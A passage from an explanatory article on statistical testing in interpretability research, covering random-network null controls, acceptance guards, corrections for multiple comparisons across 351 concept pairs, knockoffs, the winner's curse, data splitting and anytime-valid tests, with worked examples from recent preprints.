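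A probe can do much better than chance even on an untrained network with random weights, a harder problem that corrections don't solve. Such a network gives "awful" the same random vector every time, so reviews that contain that word differ systematically from reviews that contain "wonderful". A probe that beats chance may therefore be using only information that was already in the words.

The proposed test therefore uses random networks as the baseline. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network and on B randomised versions of it, then calculates:

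p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 100 randomised networks, the p-value is 4/101, or 0.040, if three of them match the trained network, and 1/101, or 0.0099, if none does. Adding 1 to the top and bottom of the fraction counts the trained network as one of the draws, which keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen threshold for any number of randomised networks. A single test can get below 0.05 with 20 randomised networks, but testing 351 pairs with a Bonferroni correction requires at least 7,019.

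The preprint applies the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 randomised networks for each:

- **Sentiment in BERT.** With 1,000 film review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on randomised models. The advantage over the randomised models did grow towards the later layers.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers were significantly better than the randomised models, and their advantage was much smaller than it looked against a simple baseline that always guesses the most common label.
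- **Locations of places in Pythia-160M.** Here the researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained word vectors. The word vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. After the randomised layers, the figure was still about 38 per cent. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than that.

With this probe and these sentences, the sentiment result gives no good reason to credit BERT's trained layers. It doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment, because a test can miss a real difference. The experiment with places is better designed for a claim about layers because it keeps the trained word vectors, which separates what the later layers add from what those vectors already contain. Randomising the whole network would have mixed the two contributions.

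A random network also can't help a researcher choose between two explanations that both fit the trained network. The preprint gives a toy example in which an input of 0 or 1 is copied to two internal parts, A and B, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. If a researcher switches off B, A alone reproduces the output perfectly, and the same is true of B if A is switched off. Both explanations would easily beat a randomised network, yet each leaves out half the mechanism. To reveal the problem, the researcher needs another intervention rather than another null control. For example, setting A to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which the explanation based only on B can't account for.

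### When the control is passed but the claim fails

The preprint *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), from October 2026, measures how often this kind of gap occurs. It studies "acceptance guards", which are rules for deciding whether to accept a proposed explanation. It distinguishes descriptive tests, such as whether two representations look similar, from consequence tests, which check something else that should be true if the explanation is correct. It reports three rates:

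- **Null acceptance rate:** the share of deliberately empty or wrong candidates that the descriptive test accepts.
- **Positive acceptance rate:** the share of known correct candidates that it accepts.
- **Consequence agreement rate:** the share of accepted candidates, leaving out the nulls, that also pass the consequence test.

An example from physics shows why the first rate matters. Scientists often reduce a complicated system to a few variables and check whether those variables predict their own future. A simplification that turns every state into zero predicts its own future perfectly, because the answer is always zero. It passed this check on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, although it contains no information about any of them. It failed a second test every time, which was whether it preserved quantities chosen in advance.

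The first interpretability experiment looked for a map that translates the activations of one Pythia language model into those of another. A map passed the guard if it predicted the second model's activations well (R² above 0.5) or if the two sets of activations had a similarity score above 0.5. The score, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two sets as a whole and does not depend on the map. Randomly rotating a correct map lowered its R² to about −0.96 but left CKA at 0.61, so the map still passed. The guard accepted 12 of 20 null evaluations in the Pythia models and 12 of 15 in ESM-2, a family of models trained on proteins.

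The acceptance rates are high partly because of the "or" in the rule, since R² alone would have rejected the rotated maps. The 12 acceptances in Pythia also cover only four kinds of null, each accepted in the same three of the four pairs of models and layers. The consequence test changed an activation in the first model, used the map to make the corresponding change in the second, and checked whether both models' outputs changed in the same way. It rejected all the nulls and accepted the correct map in all four Pythia pairs.

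The second experiment found the opposite problem. The researchers trained SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They labelled each feature with the next token that was most overrepresented when the feature was active, and accepted the label if the token was more than four times as common as usual. This threshold rejected all 16 null features, which included random directions and scrambled versions of real features, so a test using only null controls would have found no fault with it.

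They then took the 150 features with the strongest associations from each of the four layers and removed each feature's contribution from the model. If a feature really contributes to predicting its token, removing it should hurt that prediction more than others. For each feature, they also removed features that were similarly active but associated with other tokens. After excluding cases with too little data, they had 405 features to compare:

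| Model and layer | Labelled features that passed | Matched features that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42% | 2% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58% | 0% |
| All | 45% | 0.5% |

Labelled features passed about 90 times as often as matched features, so the labels do carry information. But more than half of the labels the guard accepted had no support from this test.

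The test itself may have caused some of those failures. The researchers checked it with directions that should affect a particular token, and in Pythia-410M removing these often had the wrong effect. In Pythia-160M, the check worked and the test detected 90 per cent of such directions, yet only 40 per cent of the labelled features passed. When the researchers activated features where they were normally inactive, 65 per cent passed, and 70 per cent passed at least one of the two tests. The models are tiny by current standards, so the percentages may differ in larger ones.

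The same approach could test whether plural and comparative are related. If they are, adding the plural direction at a middle layer should make "worse" more likely relative to "bad". Adding it at the last layer would provide little new evidence, because the result would follow from the same vectors that gave the cosine of 0.04.

Researchers can also cherry-pick the control. In the Pythia experiment, the first three nulls that the researchers tried all failed the guard. They judged these nulls too weak, added stronger ones, and later replaced the whole set, which raised the null acceptance rate from zero to 12 out of 20. They disclose these changes in an appendix. Someone who wanted the guard to look reliable could have stopped after the first three nulls.

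## How should results from many pairs be corrected for chance?

A good null control gives a valid p-value for one pair, but we should still expect 17 or 18 false positives among 351 unrelated pairs. A correction for multiple comparisons lowers the significance threshold to account for the number of tests. The standard procedures limit one of two error rates.

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family, the set of tests that the researcher corrects together. If a researcher holds it at 5 per cent, at most one such study in twenty will contain any false positives. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. An FDR of 5 per cent allows, on average, one false positive among every twenty pairs declared significant.

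A researcher who wants to put a single pair in the title of a paper should control the family-wise error rate, because one false positive would invalidate the claim. The false discovery rate (FDR) suits a researcher who wants a list of pairs to investigate further and can tolerate a few false positives. An FDR of 5 per cent applies to the list as a whole and doesn't mean that each pair has a 5 per cent chance of being false, because the weakest pairs are more likely to be false than the strongest.

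### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Suppose the family has m tests and the researcher accepts an error rate of α. Under the Bonferroni procedure, a result is significant if its p-value is at most α/m. Each unrelated pair then has at most an α/m chance of passing. These chances add up to at most α, so the chance that any unrelated pair passes is also at most α, however the tests depend on one another.

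Holm's procedure starts at the same threshold and relaxes it:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. All the results before it are significant.

Holm's procedure controls the family-wise error rate as strictly as Bonferroni does. Suppose m₀ of the m pairs are unrelated. When the procedure reaches the first of these, it has done at most m − m₀ tests, so the threshold is at most α/m₀. A false positive therefore requires at least one of their m₀ p-values to be at most α/m₀, and the chance of that is at most α. Holm never finds fewer results than Bonferroni and needs no extra assumptions, so Bonferroni's only advantage is that it's easier to explain.

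The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the FDR:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with kα/m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its threshold. That result and all those with smaller p-values are significant.

The thresholds come from estimating what share of the passing results are false positives. With a cut-off of t, a researcher expects at most mt false positives. If k results pass, that share is about mt/k, and setting it equal to α gives t = kα/m.

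Here are the thresholds for six invented p-values, with α at 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | 0.640 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| **Number significant** | 5 without correction | 1 | 2 | 4 |

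Benjamini-Hochberg accepts 0.027 although it is above its own threshold, because 0.031, further down the list, is below its threshold.

For 351 pairs, Bonferroni requires a p-value below 0.05/351, or about 0.00014. If random directions are the right comparison for LLaMA-2, this corresponds to a cosine of about 0.059, and the plural and comparative pair, at 0.04, is well below that. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, that pair's p-value of 0.01 would be significant only if at least 71 of the 351 pairs had p-values of about 0.01 or less.

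### Enough shuffles and enough examples

Like the test with randomised networks, a permutation test needs at least 7,019 shuffles to reach the Bonferroni threshold for 351 pairs. With only that many, a pair fails if a single shuffle matches its cosine. With 100,000 shuffles, a pair can still pass if 13 of them match it, so the result depends much less on luck.

More shuffles don't help if there are too few example pairs. If the researcher shuffles by reversing subtractions for one of the two concepts, reaching a p-value of 0.00014 takes at least 14 example pairs. The male-to-female direction has 11, so its cosine with another direction, however large, could never be significant in this test after a Bonferroni correction.

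*The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) works out the same limit for tests between neurons. Its experiments test whether suppressing some neurons in tiny networks, with seven or eight internal neurons each, changes the activation of another across a sample of inputs. Eight neurons form 56 ordered pairs, so a Bonferroni correction with α at 0.01 requires at least 13 inputs before any link can be significant. With eight inputs, the method found no links in any of the networks because no result could have been significant. A researcher would need about 70 inputs to have an even chance of detecting a strong effect that appears in half of them.

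With 512 inputs, Bleher accepted the same links with each correction and with none. The p-values of the accepted and rejected links were several orders of magnitude apart, so every threshold fell between them. But Bleher had built these networks by hand to have clear pathways, and results from a language model are likely to include more borderline cases. Networks with random weights also gave link structures of comparable size under the same Bonferroni correction, so a strict correction can't replace a comparison with untrained networks.

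### 27 concepts, not 351

The 351 results are not independent, because each concept appears in 26 of them. If the plural direction also partly encodes word frequency, for example, all 26 of its cosines may shift.

Bonferroni and Holm remain valid in this situation. The trouble comes when a researcher treats the 351 cosines as 351 separate observations to support a general claim, such as that concept directions have positive cosines on average. Suppose each cosine is the sum of a contribution from each of its two concepts and a remainder specific to the pair. If the concepts' contributions account for a share s of the variance, then:

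variance of the average = (1 + 25s) × the variance for 351 independent values

The error bar should be 1.9 times as wide as the usual formula gives if s is 0.1, and five times as wide if s is 1, because the study then effectively has a sample of 27.

The same mistake can enter a permutation test. Suppose a researcher studies four concepts, which form six pairs, and predicts that word frequency is related to the other three. The three cosines that involve frequency are all 0.3, and the other three are all zero. If the researcher shuffles the six cosines among the pairs, only one of the 20 possible placements of the high values puts them all on pairs that involve frequency, so the p-value is 0.05. But the three high values are not independent, because they share a concept. If the researcher shuffles the four concept names instead, "frequency" is assigned to the concept with the three high cosines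 one time in four, so the p-value is 0.25.

The gap between the two p-values grows quickly as concepts are added. With 27 concepts, if the 26 highest cosines all involved frequency, shuffling the cosines would give a p-value of about one in 10³⁹, while shuffling the concept names would give 1/27, or about 0.037.

### Shuffling concepts in a study of Wikipedia

The preprint *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (Chen, 2026) provides a good model for this kind of test. Its pairs overlap in the same way, although it doesn't study the inside of a network. Chen took Wikipedia articles on 150 concepts in 20 languages and used the language model LaBSE to convert each article's opening section into a vector. The distance between two versions of an article is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. The 20 languages form 190 pairs, and each concept contributes a distance to nearly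 all of them.

Raw distances partly reflect how well LaBSE handles a language pair. Even for neutral concepts such as chemical elements, numbers and colours, the average distance ranged from 0.107 for Persian and Indonesian to 0.389 for Hindi and Chinese. Chen therefore used 30 neutral concepts as a baseline:

calibrated distance = distance for this concept − average distance for the neutral concepts in the same language pair

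The study then asks whether religion, politics, popular culture and science, with 30 concepts each, differ from the neutral set. It would be easy to treat the 190 language pairs as 190 observations, but they all draw on the same concepts. Chen instead shuffled the concepts:

1. Pool the 30 religious concepts with the 30 neutral ones.
2. Randomly relabel 30 of the 60 as "religion" and the rest as "neutral".
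3. Recompute the baseline for every language pair from the newly labelled neutral concepts, then the average calibrated distance for "religion".
4. Repeat 10,000 times and count how often the shuffled average is at least as far from zero as the real one.

The third step matters because the baseline depends on which concepts count as neutral, so it has to change with every shuffle.

Chen then applied Holm's procedure to the four domains. Researchers often report Holm's results as adjusted p-values, which they can compare directly with 0.05. With four domains, they multiply the smallest p-value by 4, the next by 3, and so on, and never let an adjusted value fall below the one before it.

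| Domain | Average calibrated distance | p-value | Multiplier | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | +0.034 | 0.002 | 4 | 0.007 |
| Science and technology | −0.024 | 0.010 | 3 | 0.030 |
| Popular culture | −0.009 | 0.342 | 2 | 0.683 |
| Politics | +0.005 | 0.653 | 1 | 0.683 |

Articles on religion therefore differed more between languages than neutral articles did, and articles on science differed less. However, when Chen replaced LaBSE with two other models, the result for science held up but the one for religion was no longer significant, with adjusted p-values of 0.37 and 0.76. A larger correction would not have revealed this, because the original result for religion would still have had an adjusted p-value of about 0.02 if Chen had treated all 12 tests as one family. The correction accounts for chance differences between concepts, but not for results that depend on the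 choice of model.

Researchers can apply the same test to the 27 concepts. To check whether the language directions are more closely related to one another than other directions are, they can shuffle which concepts are labeled "language" and recompute that group's average cosine each time.

### The largest cosine in every shuffle

Shuffling the names of the 27 concepts can't test whether the strongest pair is stronger than chance, because the matrix still contains the same 351 cosines. For this question, the researcher has to create null data before computing the directions. A maximum-statistic permutation test does this and corrects for the number of pairs at the same time:

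1. Compute the absolute values of the 351 real cosines.
2. Create null data for all 27 concepts together, using a control that suits the claim, such as unrelated words matched for frequency. A word that appears in several lists must get the same replacement in each.
3. Recompute all the directions and cosines, and keep only the largest absolute cosine.
4. Repeat this B times.
5. For each real pair, calculate p = (1 + number of null maxima at least as large as its cosine) / (B + 1).

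A pair passes at 0.05 only if its cosine is higher than the highest of all 351 cosines in at least about 95 per cent of the shuffles. The resulting p-values need no further correction, so 19 shuffles are enough to reach 0.05, whereas Bonferroni would require 7,019. A few thousand would still be sensible, because 19 give a very rough estimate of the p-value.

The maximum-statistic test accounts for dependence among the cosines because the null versions contain the same overlaps as the real data. Suppose the 27 concepts were nine concepts, each listed under three similar names. Leaving aside pairs of duplicates, there would be only 36 different comparisons, each repeated nine times. Bonferroni would still divide the significance level by 351. In the maximum-statistic test, the repeated cosines would rise and fall together in every null version, so the threshold would be close to the one for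 36 tests. When the cosines are nearly independent, the two methods give almost the same threshold.

Concept pairs that share a pole need separate treatment, because subtraction alone would push every null maximum to around 0.5 and hide results from the other pairs. The researcher can exclude pairs that share a pole, as the inclusion rule does, or convert each cosine to a number of standard deviations from its own average across the null versions before taking the maximum.

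### When Benjamini-Hochberg is valid

The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively dependent. Positive dependence means, roughly, that a low p-value for one unrelated pair never makes high p-values for the others more likely. Bleher notes that tests on the same suppressed neurons use the same data and depend on one another in an unknown way. The same may be true of tests on pairs of concepts that share a direction, so the guarantee may not hold for them.

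The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure controls the FDR under any dependence. It has the same steps, but divides every threshold by:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

For 351 tests this sum is about 6.44, so aiming for an FDR of 5 per cent with Benjamini-Yekutieli is like aiming for 0.8 per cent with Benjamini-Hochberg. On the invented list of six, the sum is 2.45 and only the smallest p-value passes. When there are few strong results, the procedure is stricter than Bonferroni. With 351 pairs, its thresholds are looser than Bonferroni's only from the seventh-smallest p-value on. Benjamini-Yekutieli makes sense when a researcher expects many related pairs and can't justify an assumption about dependence between the tests. A researcher who expects only one or two related pairs would do better with Holm or the maximum-statistic test.

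### What counts as the family

All these procedures depend on m, the number of tests, and researchers can change m by deciding which tests belong together. A practical rule is to count every test that could have been reported as the main finding. If the researcher would have reported any pair that stood out, m includes the tests for every pair on the candidate list.

Splitting the list of pairs into families weakens the correction. Suppose a researcher treats each concept's 26 pairs as a separate family and uses a threshold of 0.05/26, or 0.0019. Across all 351 pairs, this gives 0.675 false positives on average and about a 49 per cent chance of at least one, even though the chance within each family is at most about 5 per cent.

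Adding tests can also weaken a correction that controls the false discovery rate (FDR). Of the 351 pairs, the 42 that share a pole are related through subtraction, so they would probably all be significant. After accepting those 42, Benjamini-Hochberg would accept the next pair at a p-value of up to 43 × 0.05/351, or 0.006, which is 43 times the Bonferroni threshold. If the other 309 pairs were all unrelated, about two would pass. Two false positives among 44 results is within the permitted 5 per cent, but they would be the only results that looked interesting, because shared poles explain the other 42.

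The number of significant results can depend on the family, the set of tests that are corrected together, as a study of SAE features shows. In the preprint *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, and similar methods to rank SAE features in GPT-2 Small by their importance to a sentiment classifier. They then changed each feature in the model and checked whether the rankings matched the measured effects. Their uncorrected tables contain more than 30 tests, two of which had p-values below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about 1.5 such results in 30 tests.

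Many of those tests used only 20 features. When Xie and Al-Moubayed used all 116 candidate features and applied Benjamini-Hochberg, 4 of the 8 tests for a linear classifier were significant, as were 2 of the 7 for a small neural network. But SHAP and two of the other methods are mathematically identical for a linear classifier, so three of its four significant results are the same result, and only two of four distinct tests were significant.

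They also drew ten random samples of 20 features and pooled the tests from these samples. After correction, none of the 80 tests for the linear classifier was significant, and neither were any of the 70 for the neural network. The samples were too small for this to show that the rankings don't match the effects. For the linear classifier, the correlation between SHAP's importance ranking and the size of the measured effects averaged 0.26 across the ten samples, about the same as with all 116 features. A correlation that size is usually not significant with 20 features, and correcting for 80 tests makes it even harder to detect.

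A family of tests should also match the claims it supports. In the preprint *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) tested whether models given an ordinary prompt behave as if they were reasoning step by step. They corrected 16 tests together because these supported the paper's main claims, and treated 24 robustness checks as a separate family. Seven of the 16 tests were significant before correction, and six were significant after Holm's procedure.

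The result that lost significance after correction was a negative control, on simple arithmetic that shouldn't need several steps. Its p-value rose from 0.046 to 0.461, which helped the paper because a significant control would have cast doubt on the method. A strict correction protects readers from false claims, but it also makes it easier for controls to pass. The control scored 0.58, compared with 1.41 for the same model on the maths problems that did need reasoning. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a non-significant control is not the same as a score of zero. Researchers should therefore report a control's uncorrected effect size as well as its corrected p-value.

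Some claims need no correction because they require several tests to all succeed. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) proposed simple rules for how three models that work with tables, including a version of TabPFN, make predictions. They accepted a rule only if it met four conditions. For example, it had to agree closely with the model's predictions and survive an intervention that kept only the parts the rule named. One rule met all four conditions on 40 of 49 datasets, and another on 43.

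These conditions were fixed cut-offs, but the same logic applies to significance tests. If a claim requires four tests to pass at 0.05, the chance of wrongly accepting it is at most 5 per cent even without correction, because each extra test can only make acceptance harder. That chance grows with the number of tests when a claim needs only one of them to pass. The rule for a third model, Mitra, had an accuracy gap of 4.5 percentage points, above the permitted 3, and Biloš and colleagues reported the failure. If they had dropped that condition after seeing the result, they would have needed to account for the choice.

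### Knockoffs

SAE features are often so closely correlated that testing them one at a time gives a long list of near-duplicates. Researchers can use knockoffs to consider all the features together while controlling the false discovery rate. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature, generated without using the labels. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but adds no information about the label.

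1. Generate a knockoff for every feature.
2. Train one classifier on all the originals and knockoffs together.
3. For each feature, calculate W = size of the original's weight − size of the knockoff's weight.
4. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most the target FDR.
5. Select the features with W ≥ t.

An irrelevant feature is no more useful to the classifier than its knockoff, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive values are due to chance.

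*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025), a single-author preprint, applied this to Pythia-70M, a small language model, using sentiment labels for 4,096 sentences from film reviews. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of an SAE's 32,768 features and selected 129 of them at a target FDR of 10 per cent. The threshold was 0.158, so at most 11 features can have had a W of −0.158 or lower, since (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and a twelfth would have raised the ratio above 0.1.

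The method's guarantee holds only if the knockoffs match the real distribution of the features. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), but SAE features are zero much of the time and otherwise usually positive. A feature could therefore score higher than its knockoff just because the copy was poor. This makes the 10 per cent a target, and Enkhbayar doesn't check whether the selection met it. The study also used only one random seed, so readers can't tell how many of the 129 features would be selected again with new knockoffs.

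The FDR limits the errors among the 129 selected features, not the number of relevant features among the 383 left out. Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75 per cent of the 512 features are noise or spurious correlations therefore doesn't follow. A relevant feature can miss the threshold because its effect is weak or the sample is too small. Because a knockoff test measures what each feature adds to the rest, a relevant feature can also miss if another feature carries the same information.

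The reported figures are also weak evidence that some of the 383 features left out are relevant. If all of them were noise, their values of W should average about zero, or slightly less because selection removed the largest positive values. Their average was 0.011, with a standard deviation of 0.089. This average is about 2.4 standard errors above zero if the values are independent, which they probably aren't.

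Enkhbayar also cites the gap between the two groups. The average W of the selected features is 5.4 times the average absolute W of the rest. But any cut-off produces a gap, even in pure noise. Splitting normally distributed noise at its top quarter would give a ratio of about 2, so 2 is the baseline for 5.4.

Knockoffs don't apply directly to the 351 cosines because there is no label to predict, but unselected pairs are just as easy to misinterpret as unselected features. If 340 of the 351 pairs fail a Bonferroni correction, that doesn't show that those 340 pairs are unrelated. An average can also hide effects. In the Wikipedia study, the average for politics was close to the neutral baseline, but censorship was among the most divergent concepts, at +0.108, and democracy was among the most similar, at −0.068.

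To claim that two concepts are unrelated, a researcher needs to say in advance how large a cosine would matter. If the limit is 0.05, the researcher can call the pair unrelated for practical purposes only when the whole confidence interval for its cosine lies between −0.05 and 0.05. An interval from −0.02 to 0.09 includes zero, but it also includes cosines above the limit, so the result is inconclusive.

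## Can the same data be used to choose pairs and to test them?

Holm's procedure can show that the strongest of 351 pairs is probably not a fluke, but it doesn't correct the estimate of how strong that pair is. Suppose a researcher adds one direction from each pair to a model's activations and measures how far the output shifts along the other concept. If all 351 true effects are zero and each measurement has a standard error of 1, the largest measurement will be about 3, but the expected value when the same pair is measured again on fresh prompts is 0.

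Using the same data to choose a question and to answer it is called double dipping. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, trace warnings about it back to the 1940s and quote a statistician who called it "a quiet scandal" in 1992. Double dipping overestimates the chosen pair's effect, a bias known as the winner's curse. A pair usually ranks first partly because its true effect is large and partly because the noise favoured it, and only the true effect carries over to new data.

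*Valuing Winners* (2026) gives a formula for the simplest case, in which a researcher picks the larger of two averages whose true values are equal:

bias ≈ √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2π) / √n

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of single measurements, and n is the number of measurements behind each average. With standard errors of 1, the winning pair's score is too high by an average of 0.56 when there are two pairs and about 2.9 when there are 351. Halving the bias takes four times as many prompts.

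*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) points out that the curse is worst when many candidates are close together and nearly disappears when one is far ahead. In simulations by Neufeld and colleagues, an ordinary 90 per cent confidence interval contained the winner's true effect 89 per cent of the time when the signal was strong, 78 per cent when it was medium, and less than 1 per cent when there was no signal.

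A Bonferroni correction widens the interval without moving its centre. In another of their simulations, one candidate had a true effect of 4 and the others had none. The corrected 90 per cent intervals contained the winner's true effect 98 per cent of the time overall, but only 81 per cent of the time when the wrong candidate won. A researcher who chooses the wrong pair is therefore also more likely to get the size of its effect wrong.

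Double dipping can also happen when researchers don't select the best-scoring pair. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a study in which a treatment has no overall effect on a group of neurons. The researchers then split the neurons by their activity before the treatment, and those that started low appear to increase. Some of them were low only by chance, so they would have gone up without the treatment. A researcher who sorts prompts by how formal the model's answers were before steering could make the same mistake.

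### Splitting the data

The simplest remedy is to choose the pair on one set of prompts and test it on another. The researcher can explore the first set in any way, even without recording it, and ordinary tests remain valid on the second. The researcher has to fix the split before looking at any results, and preregistration can document this.

Splitting the data leaves less information in each half. Suppose one pair has a true effect of 4 standard errors and the other 350 have none. Testing all 351 pairs on all the prompts, with a one-sided Bonferroni threshold, finds the real effect about 64 per cent of the time. If the researcher instead picks the largest effect on half the prompts and tests it alone on the other half, the real pair comes first only 47 per cent of the time. When it does, it passes the second test 88 per cent of the time, so the overall success rate is 41 per cent. When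 it is possible to test every pair, a correction is therefore more likely to find a real effect than a split is. The split is better when the researcher can't list everything they tried, or wants an unbiased estimate of the size of the selected effect.

Some studies need to split their data into three parts. The SAE experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used 60 per cent of its 1,200 text sequences to train the autoencoders, 20 per cent to choose labels for the features, and 20 per cent to test those labels. With only two parts, the autoencoders or the labels could have been fitted to quirks of the text used to test them.

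Splitting needs several measurements for each pair. If a researcher has only one number per pair, they can use data thinning, which Neufeld and colleagues also review. Suppose the measured effect is 3.2 with a standard error of 1. The researcher halves it to 1.6 and adds a random number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, say 0.3. They use the result, 1.9, to choose among the pairs. The remainder, 3.2 − 1.9 = 1.3, is statistically independent of that result. Doubling the remainder gives an unbiased estimate of the effect, 2.6, but with a standard error of 1.41 instead of 1. The method requires the noise to follow a bell curve with a known standard error.

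### Allowing for the choice

Conditional inference uses all the data both to choose a pair and to test it, and adjusts the test to account for the choice. Suppose the winner's estimated effect is 3.2 standard errors and the runner-up's is 3.1. Without selection, the winner's one-sided p-value would be 0.0007. But the winner had to exceed 3.1 to be chosen, so the adjusted p-value is the probability that a pair with no true effect would reach 3.2 given that it exceeded 3.1, which is 0.71. If the runner-up had been at 1.5, the adjusted p-value would have been 0.01.

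With 351 unrelated pairs, the runner-up usually scores close to the winner, so this test rarely gives a false positive. It also has little power when a real effect is only slightly larger than the runner-up. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that the resulting confidence intervals are infinitely wide on average. Adding a small amount of noise before the selection keeps the average width finite, and in their simulations it gave narrower intervals than splitting or thinning when the selections were equally good.

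Conditional methods are hard to use. Someone has to work out the mathematics for each selection rule, and there is no rule to work from if the researcher picked a square from a heat map by eye. The calculation above also assumes that the 351 measurements are independent, which may not be true of pairs that share a concept. Knockoffs, which Enkhbayar used to select SAE features, are another way to select and control errors on the same data.

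### Checking the results early

A researcher may also use the results to decide when to stop collecting data. For example, they run 100 prompts, check the p-value, and run more if it isn't yet below 0.05. Each check adds another chance of a false positive. In a simulation in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021), repeated checking gave common tests with a nominal false positive rate of 5 per cent an actual rate of up to 15 per cent.

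Anytime-valid tests keep the error rate at 5 per cent however often the researcher looks. One type works like a series of bets. Suppose the claim to reject is that a patch restores on average no more than 90 per cent of a model's normal behaviour. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets before each prompt that the score will be above 0.90. After each prompt, the gambler's money is multiplied by:

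1 + λ × (score − 0.90)

λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing the score. If the claim is true, the bets are fair at best, so the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. If the gambler reaches £20, the researcher can reject the claim and stop. With λ at 0.5 and scores around 0.972, the money grows by 3.6 per cent per prompt and passes £20 after 85 prompts.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applied this method to GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Restoring 13 of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, recovered an average of 0.972 of its normal preference for the right name. The betting method needed 102 prompts to establish that the average was at least 0.90, while an older method, which allows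 for the most variable scores possible, needed 1,875.

The comparison is between two anytime-valid methods, so it doesn't show how much power a researcher loses by looking early. In one case from *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), an ordinary test with a fixed sample of 2,676 has 95 per cent power and its anytime-valid counterpart has 73 per cent. In an example in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026), power fell from 90 to 44 per cent with a standard betting-type method, but was 91 per cent with the paper's own method, which allows a sample about 2 per cent larger. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains that the loss depends on how well the bets suit the true effect. Stopping early may also make up for some of the loss. *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence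 Under Model-X* (2022) notes that researchers have to plan for a larger sample but can often stop before reaching it.

These tests account for repeated looks at one pair, but not for choosing among 351 pairs. Asiaee recommends adding a Bonferroni correction for that choice. Three attention heads recovered 0.964, almost as much as 13 heads did, so even a precise, high score doesn't identify which set of heads is the mechanism.

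### What fresh prompts can show

In an October 2026 preprint, Guo and colleagues tested whether the scores used to discover SAE features predict the effects of intervening on those features. They split their prompts, using 7,063 to choose features and another 1,755 to measure the effects. The study covers GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, each with one SAE at one layer, and 11 tasks, such as naming capitals and simple addition.

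One experiment selected the features whose activity had the strongest linear relationship with the model's confidence in the right answer. In each model, steering slightly along these features on the new prompts changed that confidence by a median of less than 1 per cent of what the relationship implied. Estimates from gradients were almost exactly right, and they were also more reliable than the linear relationship for the effects of removing single features.

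The winner's curse probably doesn't explain most of such a large gap. A feature can be active whenever the model is confident without causing that confidence, and using separate prompts to choose and test the feature doesn't change that. The fresh prompts were useful because the researchers ran interventions on them. If they had only recomputed the correlation, many of these features would probably have passed.

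Guo and colleagues then chose sets of up to ten features per task by different scores and removed each set on held-out prompts. The sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in every combination of model and task. They also had larger effects on average than sets chosen by a more elaborate importance score in three of the four models. The team designed this comparison before running it but after seeing the overall results, so it is weaker evidence than the single-feature removals, which they had specified in advance. They also used the test prompts to set the steering strengths, so they call the steering comparisons descriptive only.

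The results apply to these four networks on prompts like these. They don't show whether a retrained GPT-2 would have similar features with similar effects.

### New prompts, same network

That limit matters especially for studies of concept pairs. The cosine between two directions in LLaMA-2 depends on the network's weights. Among 351 unrelated pairs, one will have a cosine of about 0.05 just because training happened to align the two directions slightly. Steering along one of them may then shift the other concept a little on every prompt. The researcher could confirm this shift on a million new prompts without learning whether the two concepts are related.

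It helps to separate three parts of the measurement:

measured alignment = what recurs in networks trained this way + accident of this network + measurement noise

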